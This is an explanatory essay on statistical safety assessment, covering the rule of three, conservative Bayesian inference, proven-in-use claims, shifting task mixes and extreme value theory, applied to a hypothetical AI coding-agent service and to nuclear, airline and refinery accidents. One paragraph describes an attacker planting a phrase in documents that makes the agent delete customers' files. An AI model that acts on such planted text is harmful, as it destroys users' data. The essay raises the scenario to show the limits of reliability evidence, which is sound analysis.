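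Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much a development method's past successes show about its next product. If the method has worked on all *n* earlier products, and the assessor had no idea beforehand how often it would work, the chance that it works on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, or 92%, which leaves a substantial chance that the new product falls short. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. They concluded that adding such a history to a long test without failures would make an assessor more confident, but not dramatically so.

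A more promising approach is to argue that the system contains no faults capable of causing a severe failure. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that engineers' precautions are mostly meant to prevent or remove faults. Evidence that the engineers took these precautions therefore supports the claim that no faults remain more strongly than the claim that the failure rate is below a particular figure.

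A fault-free system never fails, so an assessor who is 90% confident that a system is fault-free can be at least 90% confident that it will get through its whole life without a failure. Without evidence that the system is fault-free, the assessor would have to show a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 demands or lower to be as confident about a system that will face 10,000 demands.

But a 90% chance of perfection isn't enough. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of an aircraft system that is probably fault-free but would fail on 1% of flights if it did contain a fault. Few people would accept that risk. Failure-free operation is evidence against such a serious fault, because a system that had one would soon have failed.

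### How conservative Bayesian inference finds the worst prior

An assessor who combines these two kinds of evidence may have good grounds for saying that a system is 50% likely to be fault-free, but no idea how often it would fail if it does have faults. Ordinary Bayesian calculations need a probability for every possible failure rate, so the assessor would have to make most of them up.

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids this. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend, and the method searches all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that leads to the worst conclusion. In the version by Strigini and Povyakalo, the calculation for the agent service goes as follows:

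1. The assessor gives the service a 50% chance of being fault-free. The other 50% covers every failure rate above zero, and the assessor says nothing about how to divide it.

2. The search considers only priors that put this second 50% on a single failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that this is safe, since for any way of spreading the 50% over many rates, there is a single rate that gives a prediction at least as pessimistic.

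3. For each possible rate, the method works out how likely the clean record would be, and uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability that the service is fault-free.

4. It then calculates the chance that the next two years will also be clean.

5. It reports the lowest chance it finds.

The table shows some of the rates that the search would cover, assuming the service has completed 10 million tasks without a failure and will handle 10 million more.

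| Failure rate if the service has a fault | Chance that a faulty service has a clean record | Updated chance that the service is fault-free | Chance of two more clean years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million tasks | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 5 million | 14% | 88% | 90% |
| 1 in 11.3 million | 41% | 71% | 83% |
| 1 in 50 million | 82% | 55% | 92% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99% | 50% | 99.5% |

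The most worrying fault causes failures at an intermediate rate, low enough to have caused none in the past two years but high enough to cause one in the next two. If a faulty service failed once in a million tasks, it would almost certainly have failed already, so the clean record nearly proves that the service is fault-free. If it failed once in a billion, we could learn almost nothing from the record, but the next two years would probably be clean anyway.

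Let *x* be the chance that a faulty service completes 10 million tasks without a failure. If the assessor starts at 50%, the chance of two more clean years is (1 + *x*²)/(1 + *x*). The minimum is 83%, which occurs when *x* is √2 − 1, or about 0.41, corresponding to one failure in 11.3 million tasks.

So an assessor who can defend a 50% chance that a system has no faults, and nothing else, can claim at least an 83% chance of two more years without a failure, compared with the even odds that follow from near-ignorance.

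### How much of the conclusion comes from the prior?

The 83% depends heavily on the assessor's initial 50% confidence that there are no faults. With the same 10 million clean tasks, an assessor who started at 90% could claim a 97% chance of two more clean years. Starting at 10% would support a claim of only 48%, and starting at 1% only 18%. An assessor who could not justify any initial confidence that there are no faults, or any other limit on the failure rate, could not put a figure on the chance of two more clean years.

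The figure also falls as the forecast gets longer. An assessor who starts at 50% could claim only about a 60% chance of 20 more years without a failure. Over still longer periods, the guaranteed figure falls back towards 50%.

The assessor's assumptions about a faulty service can matter even more. Suppose they keep the 50% chance of fault-freeness but spread the other 50% evenly over every failure probability from 0 to 1. They then get only about a 1 in 20 million chance of a severe failure in the next two years, because the clean record rules out nearly all of those probabilities. The worst case under CBI was 17%. Both calculations use the same record and the same belief in fault-freeness, so the whole difference comes from an assumption that the assessor may have made only for convenience. The even spread implies that a faulty service would fail on half its tasks on average, and Strigini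 and Povyakalo call this apparent caution "deceptive".

Salako and Muhammad (2025) apply the method to more detailed beliefs in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. The assessor divides the possible failure probabilities into several ranges and says how likely each range is. The method then places the belief within each range where it gives the most pessimistic result. In one example, the goal was a 99% chance that software would handle its next 46 demands. With a full uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands were enough. CBI required 46,861 when it used only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges. About nine-tenths of the longer test therefore made up for leaving out detail in the prior that the assessor might not have been able to defend.

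A prior that is conservative for one question may not be conservative for another. For example, the belief that faulty software fails almost every time is alarming before a test, but it leads to great confidence after a few successes. An assessor therefore has to repeat the search for a conservative prior for each new claim or record. CBI also depends on its other assumptions. Salako and Muhammad note that even small departures from independence between failures can change the results considerably.

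A single severe failure would overturn an argument that relies on the system probably having no faults. The assessor would know that the system had a fault, and if they had stated only one belief at the start, the argument could no longer guarantee any chance of future success above zero. Strigini and Povyakalo think this is appropriate. When a product with a reputation for being free of design faults fails, engineers normally withdraw it until they find the cause. Assessors who want a conclusion that survives a failure need to state more beliefs at the start, such as how likely it is that any remaining fault would cause failures only very rarely.

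A good prior could shorten the record the fictional company needs for its coding agent by thousands of years. Fault-free would mean that the agent, together with all its safeguards, could never cause unacceptable harm. An assessor starting from near-ignorance would need about 10,000 clean quarters, or 2,500 years, to bring the chance of harm in the next quarter down to 1 in 10,000. If the assessor could defend a 90% chance that the system is fault-free, CBI would require about 390 clean quarters, or 98 years. At 99%, the requirement would fall to 37 quarters, or a little over nine years.

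The company would still have to justify the 90% or 99%. Strigini and Povyakalo thought engineers might achieve fault-freeness in inherently simple products, such as some protection systems. A coding agent that can write almost any program is a much harder case. The best support for the company's percentage would be data on how often the same safeguards had worked completely on similar agents, but such data are scarce even for ordinary software. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false.

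## Does a past record still apply after the system or its use changes?

An operator that applies the rule of three to the agent service's two-year record of 10 million tasks assumes that one version of the system handled every task, that the operational profile (the mix of tasks, users and conditions) will stay the same, and that each task's outcome is independent of the others. An AI service is likely to break all three assumptions within two years.

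### How each assumption affects the bound

Suppose the operator replaced its AI model after 18 months. If the old model's record no longer applies, only the new model's 2.5 million tasks without a severe failure count, and the upper confidence bound rises from 1.5 to 6 severe failures a year.

A change in use can matter more than a change of model. When one task in a hundred allowed the agent to delete something important, the service handled 50,000 such tasks a year, and the bound was 1.5 disastrous deletions a year. If customers come to trust the agent and one task in ten allows such a deletion, the service will handle 500,000 such tasks a year, and the bound will rise to 15 deletions a year even though the software is the same.

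Dependence between tasks reduces the number of independent trials in the record. If customers submit near-identical jobs in batches of 1,000, and each batch succeeds or fails as a whole, the 10 million tasks amount to only 10,000 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate per task then rises from 3 in 10 million to 3 in 10,000. The yearly bound changes from 1.5 severe failures to 1.5 failed batches, each containing 1,000 severe failures.

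### "Proven in use"

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, lets engineers argue that existing software is "proven in use". The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. An annex lists how many failure-free hours or demands each level needs. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, note that the argument requires past experience with an identical system under identical conditions of use.

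Some developers put in the numbers without checking the conditions, according to Ladkin and Littlewood's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2015). They describe a client who wants to run SIL 3 software on an existing operating system and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of the relevant function. SIL 3 allows fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, so the rule of three requires 30 million failure-free hours. The annex requires 300 million, as a table in Daniels and Tudor's *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022) shows. However, a longer log would not solve the client's main problem.

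An operating system keeps information in memory from start-up to shutdown, so what happens in one hour can depend on what happened earlier. One trial is therefore a whole session, and its input is everything that arrived during the session, including the order and timing. Sessions almost never repeat exactly. The client's figures are valid only if future sessions follow the same distribution as past ones, and Ladkin and Littlewood call it a "mystery" how anyone could show this in practice.

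They would want the client to establish several things before using the numbers:

- The software's output depends only on its current input, or the software returns to a known state before each trial.
- The chance of failure stays constant over time.
- Future inputs have the same distribution as past inputs.
- The logs include every failure, even those that other failures masked.
- Nothing outside the logs, such as an unnoticed feature of the surroundings, affects the result.

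"The same distribution" here means an identical one. Some critical software has a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. A vendor would naturally leave this mode out of the operating history. If the client's application occasionally sends that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even if its inputs otherwise match the history. In another case, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

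Some systems come close to meeting the conditions. A nuclear protection system normally resets after shutting down the reactor, so it starts each trial in the same state, and testers can easily tell whether it responded correctly. An AI agent that carries notes from one task to the next is much further from meeting them. Random variation in a model's answers would violate Ladkin and Littlewood's requirement that software be deterministic, but this matters less because the rule of three requires only a constant chance of failure.

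Daniels and Tudor reject most statistical claims about software because they think the chance of failure is seldom constant. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it had started running on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. Running a thousand copies would not have revealed the fault sooner, because they would all have reached 29 February at the same time. Daniels and Tudor also argue that engineers should restart the count after any change to the software unless they can justify keeping the old data.

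Salako and colleagues consider the standard's requirement for an identical system "too Draconian". After a small change, the old record is no longer a sample of the process the assessor wants to predict. But small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability, so the record is still relevant, though less so, and it is difficult to work out how much less.

### Moving a bound to a new mix of tasks

If only the mix of demands changes, an assessor can calculate the effect. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (2016), Bishop and Povyakalo sort demands into classes, such as different kinds of reactor incident. For each class, the assessor divides its share of future demands by its share of the record, then multiplies the old bound by the largest of these ratios to get a safe bound for the new use. The method is cautious because it assumes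 that all the failure probability not ruled out by the clean record lies in the class whose share grew by the largest factor. In the agent service, the share of tasks that allow an important deletion rose from 1% to 10%, a ratio of 10, which is why the bound rose from 1.5 to 15.

A class that was rare in the record can cause a much larger jump. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 clean tests in five classes, which support a 95% bound of 1 failure in 1,000 demands. Only six of the tests, or 0.2%, belong to the rarest class. If that class turns out to make up 10.2% of real demands, the ratio is 51 and the bound rises to about 5%. (An exact calculation gives 4%.)

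The remedy takes fairly little extra testing if the engineers think of it in time. Another 300 tests of the rare class without a failure would lower the bound to about 0.22%. If the engineers added 300 such tests in every class, running 50% more tests than originally planned, the bound would stay at 1 in 1,000 even if any class's share rose by ten percentage points.

The method assumes that the software has not changed and that the chance of failure within each class is the same as before. Whether the second assumption holds depends on how the assessor defines the classes. If "deleting a file" covers both holiday photographs and patient records, a shift from photographs to patient records would raise the danger without changing any class's share.

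### When more clean tests lower confidence

An assessor may suspect that successes come in runs without knowing how long the runs are. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, model this with two unknowns, the chance that a test fails and the chance that a failure follows another failure. If the second is higher than the first, failures cluster. They use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to find the worst conclusion consistent with the assessor's doubts.

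A small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on a system's failure rate. In one example, software passes 100,000 tests, and the assessor has some prior confidence that it fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% bound is 4.7 failures per 100,000 demands. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that failures cluster, the bound rises to 1 failure in 10 demands, more than 2,000 times higher.

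As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence eventually falls, because they increasingly favour the explanation that results are perfectly clustered, meaning the software either passes every test in the series or fails them all. Software with a 9 in 10 chance of passing them all and a 1 in 10 chance of failing them all has a 90% chance of a clean record, however long the series. Software that independently fails once in 100,000 demands has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests, but only about a 0.005% chance of passing a million. In practice, a perfectly clustered clean record might mean that the tests were all easy or that the checking program was missing failures.

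If the software could be fault-free, confidence does not collapse in this way, because fault-free software explains a clean record even better. But confidence may stay below the target. Under Salako and Zhao's formula, an assessor who starts with 70% confidence that the software is fault-free and a 1% suspicion of clustering can never get above 98.6% confidence in a bound of 1 in 10,000. One or two failures early in a long test can help, because they show that the tests do not all pass or fail together.

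For the agent service, more tasks of the same kind may add little, but evidence that the tasks were varied and that the operator would have noticed a failure could add much more.

### Claims that a new version is no worse

An assessor who cannot treat two versions as identical may still have good reason to think the new one is at least as safe. Salako and colleagues express this belief as a probability and combine it with the clean records of both versions. They stress that different reasons justify different degrees of confidence. The argument is strong if engineers add an independent safety monitor to an existing system, because the new version should fail only in situations where the old one would have failed too. Fixing a known bug is also likely to help, but fixes sometimes introduce new bugs, so the assessor should check how often they have done so. The argument is weaker for a newly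 built replacement, even if its developers used better methods, because it may be an unusually poor product of a good process.

The same mathematics applies when a system stays the same and its surroundings change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has operated in a city in winter and will now operate there in summer. Adverse conditions make up 14% of driving situations in winter and 9% in summer, so the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. For each season, the assessor is also 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 situations.

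After 200 clean situations in summer, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 clean situations from winter raises this to 89.9%. About 120 more clean summer situations would have raised it as much, and further winter driving adds less and less. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the car's software fixed and left updates to future work. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, mention an earlier study in which Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and others applied this kind of reasoning to changing vehicles.

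A very long record for the old version can reduce confidence in the new one. In one of Salako and colleagues' driving examples, confidence in the new version peaks when the old version has driven around 500 million clean miles, then falls as the old record grows. The extra miles make it more believable that the old version was nearly perfect, but they don't rule out a nearly perfect version having a poor successor, and under CBI the assessor must assume the worst case that has not been ruled out. To avoid this drop in confidence, the assessor would need evidence that the two versions are similar, as well as a belief that the new one is probably better.

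### Expanding in stages

New systems present a circular problem, which *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes for driverless cars. Uncertainty about their safety is a reason not to allow large-scale use, but only large-scale use can remove that uncertainty. The usual answer is to start with small-scale use and expand.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how fast an operator can expand, using a method they call "confidence bootstrapping". The operator chooses an acceptable chance of a mishap and states its initial confidence that the system has no dangerous faults. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) then gives the amount of further operation that a clean record supports, as a multiple of past operation. For example, an operator with 80% initial confidence that accepts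 a 10% chance of a mishap can allow further operation equal to three times what it has already completed.

Suppose such an operator starts with one vehicle. After a clean month, it can run three vehicles for a second month. It then has four vehicle-months of experience, enough to justify 12 more, and might run nine vehicles in the third month. If that month is also clean, it has 13 vehicle-months of experience and can justify another 39, enough to run nine vehicles for just over four months.

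A growing fleet uses up this allowance quickly. With 92% initial confidence and an accepted risk of 5%, the multiple is five, so a fleet of constant size that has had one clean year can run for five more. If the fleet has instead grown steadily from zero and keeps growing at the same pace, the allowance lasts only about another 1.45 years, because more vehicles share it.

Bootstrapping still needs the assumptions behind pooling. Each trip must have the same small chance of a mishap, and the vehicles and their use must not change as the fleet grows. The operator must also justify its initial confidence. Keeping the threefold multiple with a 1% risk instead of 10% would require 98% initial confidence. Bishop and colleagues think a driverless car for public roads is too complex for anyone to have much confidence that it has no dangerous faults. For such cars, they use this calculation only as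 an approximation during early testing.

### AI models that last two months

AI developers may not have time to finish a staged expansion before the next model arrives. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and Opus 5.5 on 22 September, 60 days later. If a model runs for 60 days without a severe failure and its predecessors' records don't count, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 3 ÷ (60/365), or about 18 severe failures a year. A model that averaged one severe failure every 20 days would still have a 5% chance of a clean record over those 60 days.

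Suppose the agent service introduced a new model in four two-week stages. The first stage would have 100,000 tasks, and each later stage would have three times as many as all the earlier ones combined, so the next three would have 300,000, 1.2 million and 4.8 million. The model would complete all 6.4 million tasks on day 56, four days before a successor arrived on the Opus timetable.

Pooling the models gives a lower figure, but that figure limits their average failure rate, not the rate of any one model. If the service used twelve models in two years, for about 60 days each, the clean record puts an upper limit of 1.5 a year on the average. One of the twelve could still have had a rate of 18 a year if the other eleven had a rate of zero. The average is evidence about the next model only if there is reason to think that model will be no worse than a typical earlier one.

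People also change how they use a model, sometimes without a new release. A new tool creates a class of tasks with no record. If 5% of tasks use a new payment tool, Bishop and Povyakalo's approach cannot rule out that all of those tasks will fail, so its upper bound on the failure rate is at least 5%, no matter how many other tasks succeeded.

Longer tasks raise a similar problem. If the 10 million tasks took ten minutes each, the record contains about 1.7 million hours of work. If the risk per hour stayed constant, a ten-hour task would have a bound of 1.8 in 100,000, sixty times that of a ten-minute task. But no task in the record ran longer than ten minutes, so the record can't show whether the risk stays constant. Daniels and Tudor point out that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives no assurance that the program can run for two hours. Their example is a counter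 that works 65,535 times and then fails on the next. An agent's small mistakes might build up in the same way over a long task.

Growth in use raises the expected number of failures without changing the chance of failure per task. If the agent service grows from 5 million tasks a year to 50 million, the upper bound on expected failures rises from 1.5 a year to 15. Under confidence bootstrapping with a multiple of five, its 10 million clean tasks would support another 50 million tasks. That would last ten years at the old rate but one year at the new rate.

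Attackers cause the most trouble for a statistical argument because they look for inputs that make the system fail. Once they find one, a clean record from before the discovery is no guide to what happens afterwards. Suppose a phrase in a document makes the agent delete a customer's files, and the phrase appears by chance in one task in 100 million. There is a 90% chance that none of the 10 million tasks in the record contained it. An attacker who discovers the phrase could put it into thousands of documents in an afternoon. If 1% of tasks then contained it, the phrase would be a million times more common than before.

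Safety cases for AI models have to account for these changes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), a draft argument that an AI agent is honest enough to use, includes a separate claim that the agent's error rate will not rise above a set limit during deployment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a simpler example, which argues that a new version of a model is safe because two earlier versions have been in safe use for over a year and the new one does at least as well on their safety benchmarks. The paper cautions that such reasoning depends on how well the tests represent real use. The benchmarks would support the claim that the new version is no worse, but only for the kinds of task they include.

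### How much can carry over to the next model?

An assessor should still give the old record partial credit, because successive models from one developer usually have much in common, including training methods, and the operator may run them behind the same safeguards. In the earlier example, 10 million clean tasks raised the probability that the service was safe from 50% to 73%. Suppose the assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that a new model is exactly as safe or dangerous as the old one, and would otherwise return to 50%. The probability that the new model is safe is then 0.8 × 73% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 68%. This keeps most of the original gain, which was modest. With only a 20% chance that the models are alike, the probability would be about 55%.

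A past record is more likely to still apply to a safeguard that stays in place while the models change. Suppose the agent service blocks any bulk deletion that a person has not approved. The safeguard's exposure is the number of times an agent attempted such a deletion, whichever model it was using. If the safeguard stopped all 200 attempts in two years, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing is 1.5% per attempt. That bound can still apply to a new model if its attempts resemble the old ones. But if the new model makes 1,000 attempts a year instead of 100, the bound on expected unapproved deletions rises from 1.5 to 15 a year.

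To make either argument, the operator needs records of which version handled each task and under what conditions. Salako and Muhammad describe driverless-car logs that record the software version, inputs and driving conditions for each decision. The operator could also use its own update history to estimate how often a new model turned out worse than the one it replaced, which would give the assessor a better basis for the 80%.

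## Do small failures predict large ones?

Most operators' records contain many small failures and few or no severe ones. If small failures predicted severe ones, an assessor might not need the thousands of clean years that the rule of three can require. The assessor could extrapolate from the sizes of recorded failures to the frequency of much larger ones. Or, if operators with fewer minor incidents also had fewer disasters, the assessor could treat a low incident count as evidence of safety.

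### Extrapolating from short outages to long ones

Statisticians use extreme value theory to estimate how often events will occur that are larger than almost anything in their data. Hydrologists, for example, use it to plan flood defences from a few decades of river levels. In the peaks-over-threshold method, the statistician discards every event below a high threshold and fits a curve to the rest. For most distributions in common use, the amounts by which events exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that an event above the threshold *u* is also above a larger size *x* is

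(1 + *ξ*(*x* − *u*)/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale, *σ*, reflects how far events typically exceed the threshold. The shape, *ξ*, determines how heavy the tail is, the part of the distribution that holds rare, extreme outcomes. The higher *ξ* is, the more slowly events become rarer as they get larger.

Suppose a cloud service has 100 outages a year longer than 10 minutes, and the scale is 20 minutes. A 24-hour outage exceeds the 10-minute threshold by 1,430 minutes. If the shape is 0.2, the chance that one of these outages lasts that long is 15.3^(−5), or about 1 in 840,000, so the service should have one about every 8,400 years. If the shape is 0.6, the chance is about 1 in 550, or one about every 5.5 years.

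| | Shape 0.2 | Shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the outages last longer than | 25 minutes | 27 minutes |
| One in ten lasts longer than | 68 minutes | 109 minutes |
| One in a hundred lasts longer than | 2.7 hours | 8.4 hours |
| An outage over 24 hours occurs once in | 8,400 years | 5.5 years |

Typical outages are almost the same length in both cases, so the estimate depends on the few longest ones. The standard error of an estimated shape is roughly (1 + *ξ*)/√*n*, where *n* is the number of events above the threshold. With 100 outages in a year and an estimated shape of 0.4, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.13 to 0.67, which includes both 0.2 and 0.6. Even if the engineer knew that the scale was 20 minutes, a 24-hour outage could be due anywhere from once in 3 years to once in more than 500,000 years. Ten years of data with the same estimate would narrow the range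 to between about 15 and 240 years, but few cloud services stay the same for that long. Lowering the threshold would provide more data sooner, but the curve may not fit the smaller events.

Extrapolation also assumes that long outages have similar causes to short ones. Nobody could have predicted the length of AWS's four-hour storage outage in 2017 from the lengths of earlier faults, because recovery required a complete restart that engineers had not attempted for years.

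The agent service has a more basic problem, because losing a hospital's records is a different kind of failure from a timeout, however long the timeout lasts. The operator would have to measure both on one scale, such as the cost to the customer, and would need enough costly failures to fit a curve.

### What past nuclear accidents suggest

Nuclear power is a good test of the method because researchers can measure very different accidents on one scale. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) collected 174 events at nuclear facilities between 1946 and 2014 that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They put a dollar cost on each event, counting every death as $6 million, and fitted the tail to events costing more than $20 million. Events of that size now occur about once a year worldwide.

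After 1980, the losses fit a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 0.55, equivalent to a shape of about 1.8 in the formula above. The tail is so heavy that accidents ten times as costly are only about 3.5 times as rare. The 2011 Fukushima accident accounted for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 events.

Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50% chance of another loss at least as large as Fukushima's within 50 years, but warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty". For example, their estimate of the annual loss that the industry had a 1% chance of exceeding ranged from about $54 billion to $332 billion, depending on the accident rate and the tail of the loss distribution they assumed.

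The typical accident became less costly while the tail grew heavier. Among events above $20 million, the median loss fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. Someone who tracked only the median would have thought that accidents were becoming less severe. The median may have fallen partly because plants reported more of their smaller accidents.

The largest accidents may not follow the same curve as smaller ones. When Wheatley and colleagues measured accidents by radiation released instead of cost, the four largest releases, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, were far larger than expected from the smaller ones. They call such outliers "dragon kings" and think that an accident can pass a point after which one failure sets off another and nobody can stop it. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) reached the same conclusion with further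 statistical tests on these events. If that is right, extrapolating from small releases would have underestimated the danger. But only 15 releases were large enough to include in the radiation analysis, and the evidence that the top four are different was only just statistically significant.

Some nuclear experts object that past accidents are a poor guide to future ones because engineers fix the weaknesses each accident exposes, so the next one happens at a different kind of plant. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers' customers also learn from their accidents, yet insurers still find stable patterns in the losses.

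In the industry's own method, probabilistic safety analysis, engineers list the ways a plant could fail and estimate the probability and damage of each, rather than starting from past losses. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compared one such analysis with 99 recorded events and found that the recorded losses had a heavy tail, where the analysis had predicted a thin one. Specialists in the method say the comparison is partly unfair, since many analyses leave out events that start outside the plant, such as the tsunami at Fukushima. That defence of the method is reasonable, but an analysis that leaves out such events should not be cited as the total risk.

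### Do companies with fewer injuries have fewer deaths?

Many safety managers have believed that small accidents and large ones occur in fixed proportions. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer and proposed in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. If the proportions are fixed because the accidents share the same causes, a company that prevents minor injuries will also prevent deaths.

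In *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) tested whether small failures predict large ones at ten construction companies. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of injuries needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly per 100 full-time workers a year. A cut finger that needs four stitches counts the same as a death. The companies supplied monthly figures covering 17 years according to the study's front page, and 15 according to its text. The study gives the total hours worked as 3.26 trillion, which must be a mistake, since it would take roughly 100 million full-time workers over that period.

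Hallowell and colleagues found no discernible association between injury rates and deaths. They also found that 96% to 98% of the variation in injury rates was random, and that a company's past rate was little use in predicting its future rate without at least 100 months of data. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a rate of 1.0, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66.

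They conclude that injuries and deaths happen for different reasons. Their data do not prove this, because so much randomness could hide a real connection. If real differences in safety accounted for only 4% of the variation in each rate, the recorded injury and death rates would have a correlation of only 0.04, even if the underlying risks were perfectly correlated. Either way, a customer who compares two contractors by last year's injury rates learns very little about which is more likely to have a death.

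### Incidents and deaths at airlines

Airlines have the same problem, because deaths are rare and minor events are more frequent. Barnett (1997), in *Up Where We Belong?*, a presentation on air safety, compared the records of major US airlines from January 1990 to March 1996 with their passengers' risk of being killed on a flight. The correlation would be positive if airlines with more events were more dangerous. It was −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents, so the count became a worse guide to the risk of death as Barnett excluded minor events.

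There were only about ten major US airlines at the time, and with ten airlines a correlation must be stronger than about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant. Deaths were so rare that one or two crashes could determine an airline's rank. The figures therefore don't show that serious accidents make an airline safer. Passengers could not have used these counts to pick out the safest airline, but the figures don't rule out a weak positive relationship.

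Differences in reporting could also lower the correlation. An airline whose pilots report every irregularity will have more recorded incidents than one whose pilots keep quiet, and may be safer because it learns from the reports. Better reporting might also explain part of a longer trend that Barnett describes. On US domestic flights, the combined rate of accidents and incidents doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while the risk of death per flight fell by two-thirds.

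### The case for injury rates

Those who use injury rates to predict deaths can point to much larger studies. In *Take with a large pinch of salt*, a review for a British safety magazine, Cooper cites research on American mines by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, including a study of more than 25,000 workplaces. He considers this research strong evidence that injury rates can predict later deaths. He also cites evidence against, such as an Australian study in which mining deaths persisted while injuries that caused lost working time declined. Cooper thinks the question remains open.

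The two sets of findings may be compatible. Suppose that 1% of workplaces will have a death next year, and that 50% of these have low injury rates, compared with 60% of the rest. A study of 25,000 workplaces would include about 250 with deaths, enough to detect the difference, while a study of ten companies would almost certainly miss it. But learning that one workplace has a low injury rate would reduce its estimated chance of a death only from 1% to 0.83%. A relationship this weak could help a regulator decide which thousand mines to inspect, but it would give an insurer little reason to treat any one mine's low rate as proof that a disaster is unlikely.

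### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 people. Staff restarting a processing unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack, and its vapour ignited. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that BP had relied on the refinery's low personal-injury rate, which gave a false picture of its ability to prevent fires and explosions. An independent panel chaired by James Baker, a former secretary of state, found that BP had made this mistake across its US refineries.

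Personal-injury rates mostly reflect hazards such as falls and cuts. A company can reduce these with handrails and gloves while leaving unreliable gauges on a tower full of fuel. Preventing leaks, fires and explosions, which engineers call "process safety", needs its own measures. Texas City had other kinds of warnings, as three people had died there in separate accidents in 2004 alone.

Five years later, on 20 April 2010, gas from an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 workers. BP was in charge of the well, and Transocean owned the rig. The presidential commission on the disaster reported that managers from both companies were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss work.

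These cases show that a site can have a good injury record shortly before a disaster, but not how common this is. Investigators studied the two sites because of the explosions there. Many sites with equally good records have never had a disaster, and nobody investigated why.

### When small events are steps towards a large one

Small events are much more informative when they lie on the causal path to the disaster. The Chemical Safety Board identified eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004 involving the same drum and vent stack at Texas City. In six of them, a flammable vapour cloud formed at or near ground level and could have exploded if ignited. If each cloud had had a 10% chance of igniting, the chance of at least one explosion would have been 47%. An injury rate would have excluded all six if nobody was hurt, but an engineer who knew about them would have had good reason to replace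 the vent.

The crew of another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, had a similar warning in December 2009, four months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout. They had judged a test of the well's barriers successful and were replacing heavy drilling fluid with seawater when gas entered the well. They managed to close it. According to the presidential commission, the Deepwater Horizon crew might have acted very differently if Transocean had taught them the lessons of this near miss.

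The NRC has looked for such events systematically since 1979, through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. A precursor is an event that takes a reactor part of the way towards damage to its core. The NRC's analysts work as follows:

1. They screen reports from plants for events such as a loss of outside power or the failure of a safety system.

2. They put the event into a model of the plant, which describes the further failures that would have to occur before the core was damaged.

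3. They calculate the probability of those further failures, given what had already happened.

4. They classify the event as a precursor if this probability was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The lining held, so a count of accidents would not include this event, even though the NRC estimated that the chance of core damage had been about 6 in 1,000.

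A 1977 incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant was a warning of the Three Mile Island accident. A pressure-relief valve stuck open and operators misread the situation, but the reactor was running at low power and they closed off the leak in time. In 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators made a similar mistake, and part of the core melted.

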